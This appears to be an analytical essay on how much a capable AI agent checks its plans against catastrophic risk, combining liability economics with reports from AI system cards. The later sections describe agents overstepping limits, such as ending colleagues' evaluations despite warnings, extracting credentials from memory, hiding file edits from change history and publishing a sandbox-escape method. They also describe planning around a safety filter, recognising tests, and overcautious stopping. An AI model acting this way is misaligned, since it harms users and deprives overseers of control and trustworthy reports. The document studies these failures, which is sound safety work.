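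This rules out an exact model of *everything*, but an agent can control something without such a model. A thermostat is much smaller than a house and still controls the temperature well. The river agent needs to represent only what affects the dams, and may be able to do so very accurately. The difficulty is knowing what it can safely leave out. The designers of Castle Bravo also left out most of the world, and nearly all of those omissions were harmless, but not all of them.

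Extra computing power also tends to make the world more complicated. If other agents get faster computers too, their behaviour becomes harder to predict, as in the earlier example of rival superintelligences on the same river. The agent's own forecasts may also change what people do. If it announces that a valley is safe from floods, people may build houses there.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, set a different kind of limit. In these systems, a small error in measuring the starting conditions grows roughly exponentially until it spoils the forecast:

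error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/T)

Here T is the time the error takes to double. If T is two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about 20 days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about 40. More computing power reduces the starting error only if it leads to better instruments.

An engineer can build a dam that survives the next great storm without knowing when it will come. The agent can often cope with chaotic weather by planning for a wide range of conditions and adding a margin of safety. That works less well if the scheme depends on exact timing, such as lowering a reservoir just before each flood arrives. An agent with better forecasts may be tempted to use smaller margins, which would leave it more exposed when a forecast failed.

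### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

If thought and simulation can't find every flaw, an agent has to find the rest by acting. Trial and error works well when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Most algorithms essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works.

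*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that their performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in any environment from a very broad class. To keep that guarantee, an agent must keep trying every action, because each action has become the best one in some environment that fits the agent's experience so far. The paper proves that, as a result, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

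The proof assumes that the environment doesn't give the agent nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that recognised such an environment could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

The theorem doesn't apply to a bounded-optimal agent merely because it learns. Such an agent does well on average over the environments it is likely to face, without needing a guarantee for the rest. If it starts with good knowledge of dams, it can avoid opening every gate at once to see what happens. It may then never discover that some action it rejected was safe and useful, but that loss is usually small compared with destroying a valley.

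*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid new kinds of disaster. It considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy that does best if the worst of these models is true. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an unprecedented kind of event. It also eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it hands over decisions less and less often.

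This result assumes an idealised agent with unlimited computing power and a rich enough set of possible models. Roughly, the set must include models that fit all past experience but in which the unprecedented event turns out terribly, because these make the agent hold back. The guarantee can cover an agent that starts with good knowledge, but that knowledge may not make the agent much bolder. If nobody has put a whole river under a single control system before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the river alone, even if the scheme was safe according to its best model.

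Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Any round can end in catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all the rounds without one. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask for help in a constant fraction of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

They also prove a more hopeful result for mentors whose behaviour is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. If the agent can also apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, it can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. This theorem is the most relevant to an agent that starts with good knowledge, because that knowledge narrows the range of behaviour it has to learn.

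Asking for help has two limits for a superhuman agent. The agent has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar, but a flaw in its model may make a dangerous situation look like one it has handled many times. The guarantee also compares the agent with its mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor's judgement. A farmer can tell the river agent about an old mine, and an experienced engineer can object to a spillway. But if no human understands how the whole control system behaves in a severe storm, nobody can give the agent the answer it needs. To benefit from the guarantee, the agent would have to limit itself to projects that its mentors already know how to run safely.

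## How the accepted risk changes with capability

The river agent stopped checking at a risk of 1 in 50,000 because of what a day of checking costs, how much of the remaining risk it removes, and how large the loss would be. All three would probably be different for a more capable agent, which might also carry out many more plans. A formula that lawyers and economists use for how careful people ought to be can be adapted to show how the accepted risk changes.

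In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier in New York after men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break loose, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if:

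B < P × L

Hand put no figures on these quantities. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

The comparison works unchanged for a precaution that removes the whole risk. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, its burden should be compared with the expected loss that the precaution prevents, as in the river table. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the version for any amount of care. The best amount x minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm.

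### How much checking is enough

The model below applies this to an agent that checks its plans. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The agent chooses the number of units of checking, c, that minimises:

k × c + p(c) × L

Here k is the price of a unit of checking, including any delay and any other work the agent gives up. L is the loss the agent counts if the catastrophe happens, and p(c) is the residual risk after c units. Suppose that each unit removes the same proportion of the remaining risk:

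p(c) = p₀ × e^(−c/t)

The risk before any checking is p₀, and t is the number of units that reduces the risk to about 37 per cent of what it was. One more unit lowers the risk by about p/t, which saves an expected pL/t. The agent stops when that saving equals the price k, so its accepted risk is:

p* = k × t / L

If k is $1 and t is 1,000, the agent accepts a risk of one in a million when the loss is $1 billion, and one in a billion when the loss is $1 trillion. The expected loss per action is $1,000 in both cases. If the risk starts at 1 in 100, the agent spends about $9,200 on checking for the smaller loss and $16,100 for the larger one, which is less than twice as much for a loss a thousand times larger.

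With the river's figures, the formula gives an accepted risk of about 1 in 69,000. The river agent could check only in whole days, so it would stop at a risk between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000.

The starting risk p₀ doesn't appear in the formula for p*. The agent checks more dangerous plans more, so all plans that start above p* end up at the same risk. It doesn't check plans that start below p*.

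In this version of the model, the probability of a catastrophe is inversely proportional to its size, which supports the view that a capable agent would be too careful to cause a disaster by accident. But the model assumes that each unit of checking removes the same share of the remaining risk, even after thousands of units.

### When checks become less productive

In plain simulation, the risk that an agent can rule out shrinks only in proportion to the number of runs. A curve with that shape is p(c) = A/c, where A is larger for more dangerous plans. The accepted risk is then:

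p* = √(A × k / L)

The expected loss per action is √(A × k × L). If the stakes rise a hundredfold, the agent cuts the risk only tenfold, so the expected loss rises tenfold.

Checking may also be unable to reduce the risk below some floor f, for example because every simulation leaves out the same reaction. If each unit of checking removes a constant share of the risk above the floor, the accepted risk is f + kt/L. The expected loss per action is then at least f × L, however little effort checking takes.

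The table compares the three cases, with A set at 0.001 and the floor at 1 in 100 million. Each cell gives the accepted risk and the expected loss per action.

| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Each unit removes the same proportion | Risk falls as A/c | Same proportion, but with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 million; $1,000 | 1 in 1 million; $1,000 | 1 in 990,000; $1,010 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 million; $1,000 | 1 in 10 million; $10,000 | 1 in 50 million; $2,000 |
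| $10 trillion | 1 in 10 billion; $1,000 | 1 in 100 million; $100,000 | 1 in 99 million; $101,000 |

At $1 billion it hardly matters which curve is right, but at $10 trillion the expected losses differ by a factor of about 100. Experience with small projects is therefore a poor guide to which curve applies to large ones.

An agent near the floor can still decline to act. With a possible loss of $10 trillion and a starting risk of 1 in 100, it would spend about $18,000 on checking and still face an expected loss of $101,000. It should go ahead only if the action is worth more than about $119,000.

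### Why checking may not get cheaper

Computing power tends to get cheaper, which would lower k. But k also includes the value of whatever else the agent could have done with the time, and that value would rise with capability because a more capable agent can do more in an hour.

Suppose an hour of checking uses $10 of hardware and displaces other work worth $90, and the agent needs ten hours to cut the risk to 37 per cent of its previous level. Then k × t is $1,000. Its successor does everything ten times as fast, on hardware that costs a tenth as much per hour. It needs one hour for the same checking, but that hour displaces work worth $900, so k × t is $901. With $1 billion at stake, the accepted risk falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1.1 million. If the successor's other work is also twice as valuable per task, k × t is $1,801 and the accepted risk is 80 per cent higher than the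 first agent's. As with the two programs on a faster machine, extra speed changes little if it helps checking and other work equally.

The agent might avoid this by having a copy of itself do the checking on a spare computer. The hour would then cost only $1 for hardware, and the accepted risk would fall to one in a billion. But a spare computer stays cheap only while there are more computers than profitable work for them. If computers are scarce, other users will bid up the price towards the $900 a copy could earn.

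Capability would lower the accepted risk if it sped up checking more than other work. It could raise the risk if, for instance, an agent became much better at inventing projects than at finding faults in them. Some checks also take time that a faster computer can't shorten, such as a 90-day trial of a pilot dam, and the delay matters more if the finished scheme is worth more.

### More actions

The risk to everyone else depends on how many actions the agent and its copies take. If they take a million actions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is one a year. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 63 per cent.

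When each unit of checking removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, the expected number of catastrophes is N × k × t / L, and the total expected loss is N × k × t. The table starts from k = $1, t = 1,000 and L = $1 billion.

| Change from the starting point | Actions a year | Accepted risk per action | Expected catastrophes a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | $1 billion |
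| Checking is 10 times cheaper | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $100 million |
| Checking is 10 times cheaper, with 100 times as many actions | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | $10 billion |
| Checking is 10 times dearer | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $10 billion |
| Stakes are 1,000 times higher | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | $1 billion |
| Stakes are 1,000 times higher, with 1,000 times as many actions | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | $1 trillion |

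Catastrophes become less frequent if the stakes per action grow faster than N × k × t. The total expected loss falls only if the resources needed for checking fall faster than the number of actions grows.

Total risk is harder to keep down with the other curves. If the risk falls as A/c, cutting the resources needed for checking by a factor of ten reduces the risk per action by a factor of only about 3.2, so total risk still rises if the number of actions quadruples. If the risk per action cannot fall below 1 in 100 million, a billion actions a year lead to at least ten expected catastrophes a year, even if checking takes no resources.

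These changes are also connected, because cheaper checking makes more actions worthwhile. Shavell calls the number of times people do something their *activity level*. People who bear the full harm keep acting until the benefit of one more action equals the cost of taking care plus the expected harm. At the starting point in the table, with p₀ at 1 in 100, an action costs about $9,200 to check and has an expected loss of $1,000, so it must be worth at least $10,200. If checking becomes ten times cheaper, this threshold drops to about $1,250. The agent will then take many actions it used to reject, and if the number of actions rises more than tenfold, there will be more catastrophes.

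Accepting extra harm from extra actions isn't necessarily a mistake. If the agent counts the full loss, the benefits of those actions outweigh the harm, though the people who benefit may not be the people harmed.

Shavell shows that under a negligence rule, careful people can act too often because they don't have to pay for the accidents that still happen. For example, an agent that paid only the $9,200 for checking would profit from an action worth $9,800, but society would be $400 worse off once the $1,000 expected loss was included. A regulation that required thorough checking of every plan would have the same weakness.

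### Counting only part of the loss

An agent that counts only a share s of the human loss uses s × L in place of L. If each unit of checking removes the same proportion of the risk, the accepted risk becomes:

p* = k × t / (s × L)

An agent that counts only a share s of the loss accepts a risk 1/s times as high as an agent that counts all of it. With $1 billion at stake, an agent that counts 1 per cent of the loss accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. The expected loss it counts is still $1,000, but the expected loss to the people at risk is $100,000. If the risk starts at 1 in 100, an agent that counts less than one ten-thousandth of the loss does no checking.

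If the risk falls as A/c, the accepted risk rises by a smaller factor, 1/√s, where s is the share of the loss that the agent counts. An agent that counts 1 per cent of the loss then accepts ten times the risk instead of a hundred times.

The share can also shrink as the stakes grow if the injurer can't pay for all the harm, as with the haulage firm choosing its brakes. A developer that can lose at most $10 billion would accept the same risk, 1 in 10 million, for every possible loss above that amount. At $1 trillion, the expected loss to other people is $100,000 per action, whereas an agent that counted the whole loss would have reduced it to $1,000.

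If courts can trace only one accident in four to its cause, an injurer expects to pay a quarter of the harm. Shavell notes that courts can restore the incentive to take care by multiplying the damages by four, but this doesn't help if the injurer can't pay.

The law may also excuse freak accidents. Shavell's example is a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mine and then explodes, injuring people nearby. He points out that excusing such accidents gives people less reason to learn about risks, although some argue that it does no harm because nobody could have foreseen them. An agent excused for every harm it hadn't foreseen would have no reason to look for the flaws that make up its residual risk.

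### New kinds of action

A more capable agent can attempt things nobody has done before. Anthropic has compared its more capable models to a skilled mountaineering guide who leads clients onto harder climbs. The next section discusses this comparison.

In the simplest version of the model, harder plans don't raise the accepted risk, because the agent checks them for longer. But the agent decides how long to check from its estimate of p₀, and it has little evidence for that estimate if the plan is new. Suppose it thinks a new kind of plan has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fatal flaw, when the true figure is 1 in 10. It stops checking when it believes the risk is 1 in a million, but the actual risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than the risk it accepted.

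Novelty can also make each check less productive, since the agent has fewer past failures to guide its search. If t doubles, so does the accepted risk. Or novelty may raise the floor, if the agent's simulations were built for older designs. With $1 billion at stake, raising the floor from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 makes the accepted risk about eleven times higher, and an agent unaware of the higher floor would not notice the change.

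A more capable agent could use its capability to do new things or to do familiar things with fewer resources. In the second case, the record of past failures would grow along with the number of actions. What people ask of the agent partly determines which it does.

### Copies with the same blind spot

When a million agents run the same program, one check of that program protects all of them. The check guards against the combined losses from a million actions, so with the starting figures above, the developer should keep checking until the risk from flaws in the program is one in a trillion per action. The total expected loss from such flaws is then $1,000 a year, compared with $1 billion when each action needs a separate check. This is an advantage over human professionals, whom nobody can inspect all at once.

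The same uniformity is dangerous if the copies share a flaw that the check can't find. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that conditions expose the flaw, and that each action during that year then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With a million actions a year, the average is still one catastrophe a year, but they come about a thousand at a time, in roughly one year out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, with the same average, the chance of even ten in one year would be about 1 in 9 million.

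A long period without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the copies are safe. In this example, an observer would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no accidents in ten years, whereas independent failures at the same average rate would almost certainly produce several.

Shared blind spots do less harm if the copies act one after another and people can stop the rest after the first failure. Stopping them would prevent nearly all of the thousand catastrophes, but this wouldn't help if the copies acted at the same moment or if one catastrophe was enough to end everything.

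### Giving back the gains in safety

People sometimes respond to a safer machine by using it less carefully. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the United States began to regulate car safety. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit from the 1966 rules, which required seat belts and other devices. When they held other factors constant, the rules appeared to have caused more accidents.

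Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, explain the choice drivers face when an airbag makes fast driving less dangerous. Drivers can keep to their old speed and be safer, speed up until the benefit is gone, or do something in between. They could even end up less safe than before. Theory alone doesn't determine which will happen.

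The strongest evidence for a complete offset comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers get an unusually large reward for speed, so ordinary drivers may offset less of the safety gain.

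Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including about 270 who switched to a car with an airbag and a similar number who switched to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on accidents or injuries, although engineers had predicted that early airbags would prevent a fifth of injuries. The researchers suggest that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. But they did not measure speed directly, and only 16 accidents in their sample caused a clear injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

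Studies of seat belts mostly suggest otherwise. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting, but the safety devices' engineering benefits seemed to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant evidence of compensating behaviour.

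*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to cover 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most estimates showed no such rise. A few did show one, mainly when the researchers gave more weight to populous states.

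Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are more sceptical about the benefits. Crash tests and accident reports suggest that seat belts prevent 40 to 60 per cent of deaths, while studies of whole states find reductions of about 10 per cent. They attribute the gap to research that ignores drivers' responses and the fact that careful drivers are more likely to wear belts. Some of the gap could arise simply because belt laws change only some people's belt use. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent, and a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 per cent, deaths fall by only about 12 per cent even if nobody drives differently.

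Overall, drivers seem to offset some of the gain in safety by taking more risk, but usually not all of it. An AI agent might do the same without any human psychology, because riskier and less valuable projects become worthwhile when checking takes fewer resources.

Human reviewers might also relax as the agent improves. Suppose an agent leaves a fatal flaw in 1 plan in 100,000 and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these flaws, so 1 plan in a million fails. A better agent leaves a fatal flaw in only 1 plan in a million. If reviewers trust it enough to stop reading its plans, 1 plan in a million still fails.

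### What can be measured

Economists have measured compensating behaviour in drivers, but those measurements can't be used to predict how much an AI agent or its supervisors would compensate. Developers can count an agent's actions from its logs and look up the price of its hardware. The value of the work that checking displaces is harder to estimate, especially for an agent that spends much of its time on projects nobody has tried before.

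The loss L is fairly easy to estimate for a flooded town, since insurers do it routinely, but not for a catastrophe that ends a civilisation. Researchers would have to infer the share s from behaviour, such as how much of its own reward an agent gives up to prevent harm to other people. An agent that recognised that it was being tested might behave differently.

The curve p(c) matters most, and there seem to be no measurements of it for plans with catastrophic stakes. The studies of rare outputs in language models measured how efficiently various methods estimate a known kind of event, which is an easier problem. Researchers could get closer by planting serious flaws in many engineering plans and recording how many the agent still hadn't found after one hour, ten hours and a hundred. That would show whether checking keeps removing the same share of the planted flaws or slows down. The experiment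 couldn't establish the floor for flaws that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it.

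## What current AI agents show about capability and careless harm

AI agents already change software that other people depend on, and they sometimes break it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes several such cases. Anthropic shared the model with only a few partners, mainly because it is so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By nearly every measure Anthropic has, this is its best-aligned model to date, meaning that it comes closest to behaving as intended. Anthropic also believes that it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company has released.

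### The guide on the harder climb

Anthropic explains this by comparing it to mountaineering. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on easy routes a novice guide has a fatal accident on 1 day in 10,000 and an expert on 1 day in 100,000. If the expert leads clients up routes 50 times as dangerous, their risk is 1 in 2,000 a day, five times the risk to the novice's clients.

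Anthropic gives three reasons why the same could be true of its models. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or pursues a bad aim. It often uses methods that ordinary users can't easily follow, which makes casual supervision harder. And because it usually works well on its own, users give it more access and watch it less. Anthropic adds in a separate risk report that Mythos Preview's skill with software makes it better at working around restrictions. These changes raise the stakes and weaken people's own checks in the earlier formulas.

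The guide comparison shows how danger could grow while care improves, but not whether it did. In tests that isolate a model's own choices, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used seemed less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. But staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview inside the company, nearly all with early versions. Anthropic attributes the higher rate of incidents mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to slightly worse behaviour in those early versions. The guide comparison therefore seems to explain most of the increase, but not all of it. Separating the two causes properly would require knowing how many comparable tasks each model did.

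### Overlooked effects, ignored warnings and overreach

A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model did so in a way that also took down all the similar evaluations other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

The loss of the other evaluations was a side effect, since stopping them was not part of the goal. It is harder to tell whether the model overlooked that loss. Either it didn't connect the warnings with the command it chose, or it made the connection and ran the command anyway.

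Either way, this doesn't look like a sensible decision to stop checking. Suppose the other evaluations had used $50,000 of computing, and the command had a 1 in 100 chance of ending them. Looking up what the command would stop might cost a few cents and would save an expected $500. An agent that counted its colleagues' losses and rationed its checking well would have looked. The model's behaviour fits better with the poor rationing that researchers found when they gave models a shared budget, or with giving too little weight to other people's work.

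Anthropic calls such behaviour "reckless", but explains in a footnote that it uses the word loosely, for cases where a model appears to ignore stated or common-sense safety constraints. It generally doesn't mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning or assessment of risk. So the label alone doesn't show that the model knowingly accepted a risk, which the legal definition of recklessness would require.

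Models also skip easy checks in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May, gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers and labels two of them "cheap verification skipped". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model from June, describes two similar cases. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without verifying it enough. In the other, it risked disrupting a meeting without checking its own memory, which contained a solution. These are probably the closest examples to an overlooked side effect, because a little more checking might have revealed the problem.

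In other cases the model clearly noticed an instruction, weighed it against the task, and set it aside. Some users had told Opus 4.8 not to retry a request if a service returned an error for too many requests, but it sometimes retried anyway. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the instruction's author had anticipated these errors, but argued that obeying would discard good results and conflict with the overriding goal. The likely harm was small.

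In other incidents, agents went well beyond what the user wanted. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, it edited files without permission and made sure the edits would not appear in the change history. Anthropic found clear cover-ups of this kind in fewer than one in a million of the coding sessions it monitored, and none in the final version. Most of the 2026 incidents in which laboratories' agents broke into other organisations' computers also belong in this group.

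Overreach may appear so often in the record partly because it is easy to detect. Monitoring software can flag a search for passwords, but work with a harmful consequence that neither the model nor anyone else has noticed looks ordinary until something fails.

### Signs of awareness inside the model

Anthropic also examined the internal activity of early versions of Mythos Preview during destructive or rule-breaking actions. One of its tools breaks this activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear when the model processes a particular concept, such as a security risk. Another tool translates the activity into short English descriptions, which can include made-up details.

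In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for security risks became more active as the search went on, and the descriptions included the word "risky".

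Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model represented these actions as wrong, but did find signs that it represented them as possibly unsafe. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. If so, the model knowingly accepted the risk. But the activity of a feature for risky code isn't an estimate of the probability of harm, and it doesn't show that the model compared the expected harm with the benefit of finishing the task.

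In a second, more ambiguous session, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned a way round it. Features for evasion and policy violations were active, but the English descriptions suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. An agent can therefore register that it is getting round a check without concluding that it is doing anything wrong.

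An experiment on deliberation is more informative for the theory of when to stop thinking. Anthropic took real sessions that contained a destructive action, cut them off just before it, and had the model continue each one many times. The model was less likely to do something destructive if it reasoned first, seemingly because reasoning made the risks more prominent. So at least some of the harm came from acting too soon.

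Anthropic then altered the model's internal activity directly. Strengthening patterns linked to calm and relaxation made the model reason less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns linked to frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

Strengthening a model's representation of danger does not always prevent a dangerous action. In the session with the missing credentials, the model tended to stop and refuse when Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe code. Weakening the feature also made the model less likely to search for credentials, because the idea of searching no longer came up. But in some other sessions, moderately strengthening such a feature made the bad action more likely. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the feature represents both the action and a negative attitude towards it, and that the attitude prevents the action only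 when the feature is strong enough.

These experiments used versions of Mythos Preview that behaved worse than the final one. The June model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively when pursuing a user's goal, and Anthropic reports signs that it is aware such actions are transgressive while taking them.

### How often models act destructively

To measure how often this happens, Anthropic built a test in which a model has to finish a task that is hard to complete without side effects. The model is under time pressure and cannot ask a person for guidance. It fails if it does something destructive or gives up before looking properly for a safe alternative. Another language model simulates the computer system, so the test can't damage a real one.

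The final version of Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3 per cent of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5 per cent. The wiki page *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, citing Anthropic's chart, gives total failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The total rate fell about thirtyfold, but it includes runs in which the model gave up too easily, so the rate of destructive actions may have fallen by more or less than that.

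The failure rate fell about tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so people who gave the newer model ten times as many tasks of this kind would see about as many failures as before.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by running them from points in real coding sessions where one or the other had gone on to act destructively. According to the wiki page, Mythos Preview repeated the destructive behaviour 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the size of this difference depends heavily on which sessions it uses.

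Later models have not improved steadily. Opus 4.8 acted recklessly or destructively much less than the two Opus models before it, though milder cases occurred during internal use. It also did better than all earlier Claude models on a test of "overeager" behaviour that uses impossible tasks, such as labelling a bug report that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user that the report doesn't exist, but an overeager model might create one, label it and not mention having created it.

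Mythos 5 is more capable than Mythos Preview, but its overall behaviour in Anthropic's tests was slightly worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. These are overall judgements, so they can't be added to the series of percentages, but they suggest that greater capability doesn't automatically bring better behaviour. Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview and behaves about as well. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times with the incidents in mind, which is probably a large part of why the rates are low.

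More caution can also make a model less useful. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped early, asked unnecessary questions and told them to go to bed. Anthropic had trained its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in business skills, but left that training out of Opus 4.8 because it turned out to contribute to dishonest behaviour. In a simulated vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 showed none of Opus 4.7's misaligned behaviour, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

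### How far the tests can be trusted

A test can understate the danger if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 easily told most simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble when the simulation used a real, isolated computer and long extracts from real work. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates this problem. It also objects that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It claims that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

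Anthropic's own report partly addresses the concern that Opus 4.8 recognises tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its behaviour changed only modestly. Outside groups also ran a smaller set of scenarios and used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to score the results. Opus 4.8 again did well, but all the users and tools in those scenarios were simulated, so it may still have recognised that it was being tested.

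The history of Mythos Preview is a stronger reason for caution. When Anthropic first let its staff use early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. Its automated tests did not reproduce well the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst incidents happened. Anthropic has since widened its tests, but it still advises partners not to use the final version where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

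### Consistent mistakes and random ones

If a model fails in the same way every time, testers have a good chance of finding the failure, but repeating the task won't help the model avoid it. Random failures are harder to predict but easier to average out. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of each kind models produce. As in the earlier analysis of simulations, it splits total error into bias² (the consistent part) and variance (the scatter). It defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if all of it is random.

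Suppose three programs repeatedly calculate how far to open a gate. The first is always 4 centimetres too high, so its squared error is 16 and its incoherence is 0. The second is 4 too high half the time and 4 too low the other half, so its squared error is also 16, but its incoherence is 1. The third is 1 too high on average, and each answer is 2 above or below that average. Its bias² is 1 and its variance is 4, which gives a total squared error of 5 and an incoherence of 0.8. The third program is much more incoherent than the first, even though its total error is less than a third as large.

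The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and two other versions gave similar patterns.

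Models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain some of this, so the researchers compared different runs on the same question or repair. The longer runs were still clearly more incoherent, though about as successful as the shorter ones. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence, except in Sonnet 4.

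Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more systematic as the models grew. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

The team also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

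Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. In that case a capable agent would cause an accident, but it would not have accepted the risk in order to act sooner.

A rise in incoherence doesn't mean that erratic failures become more common. If a small model has a bias² of 40 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 15, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent while the random part of the error falls by more than half.

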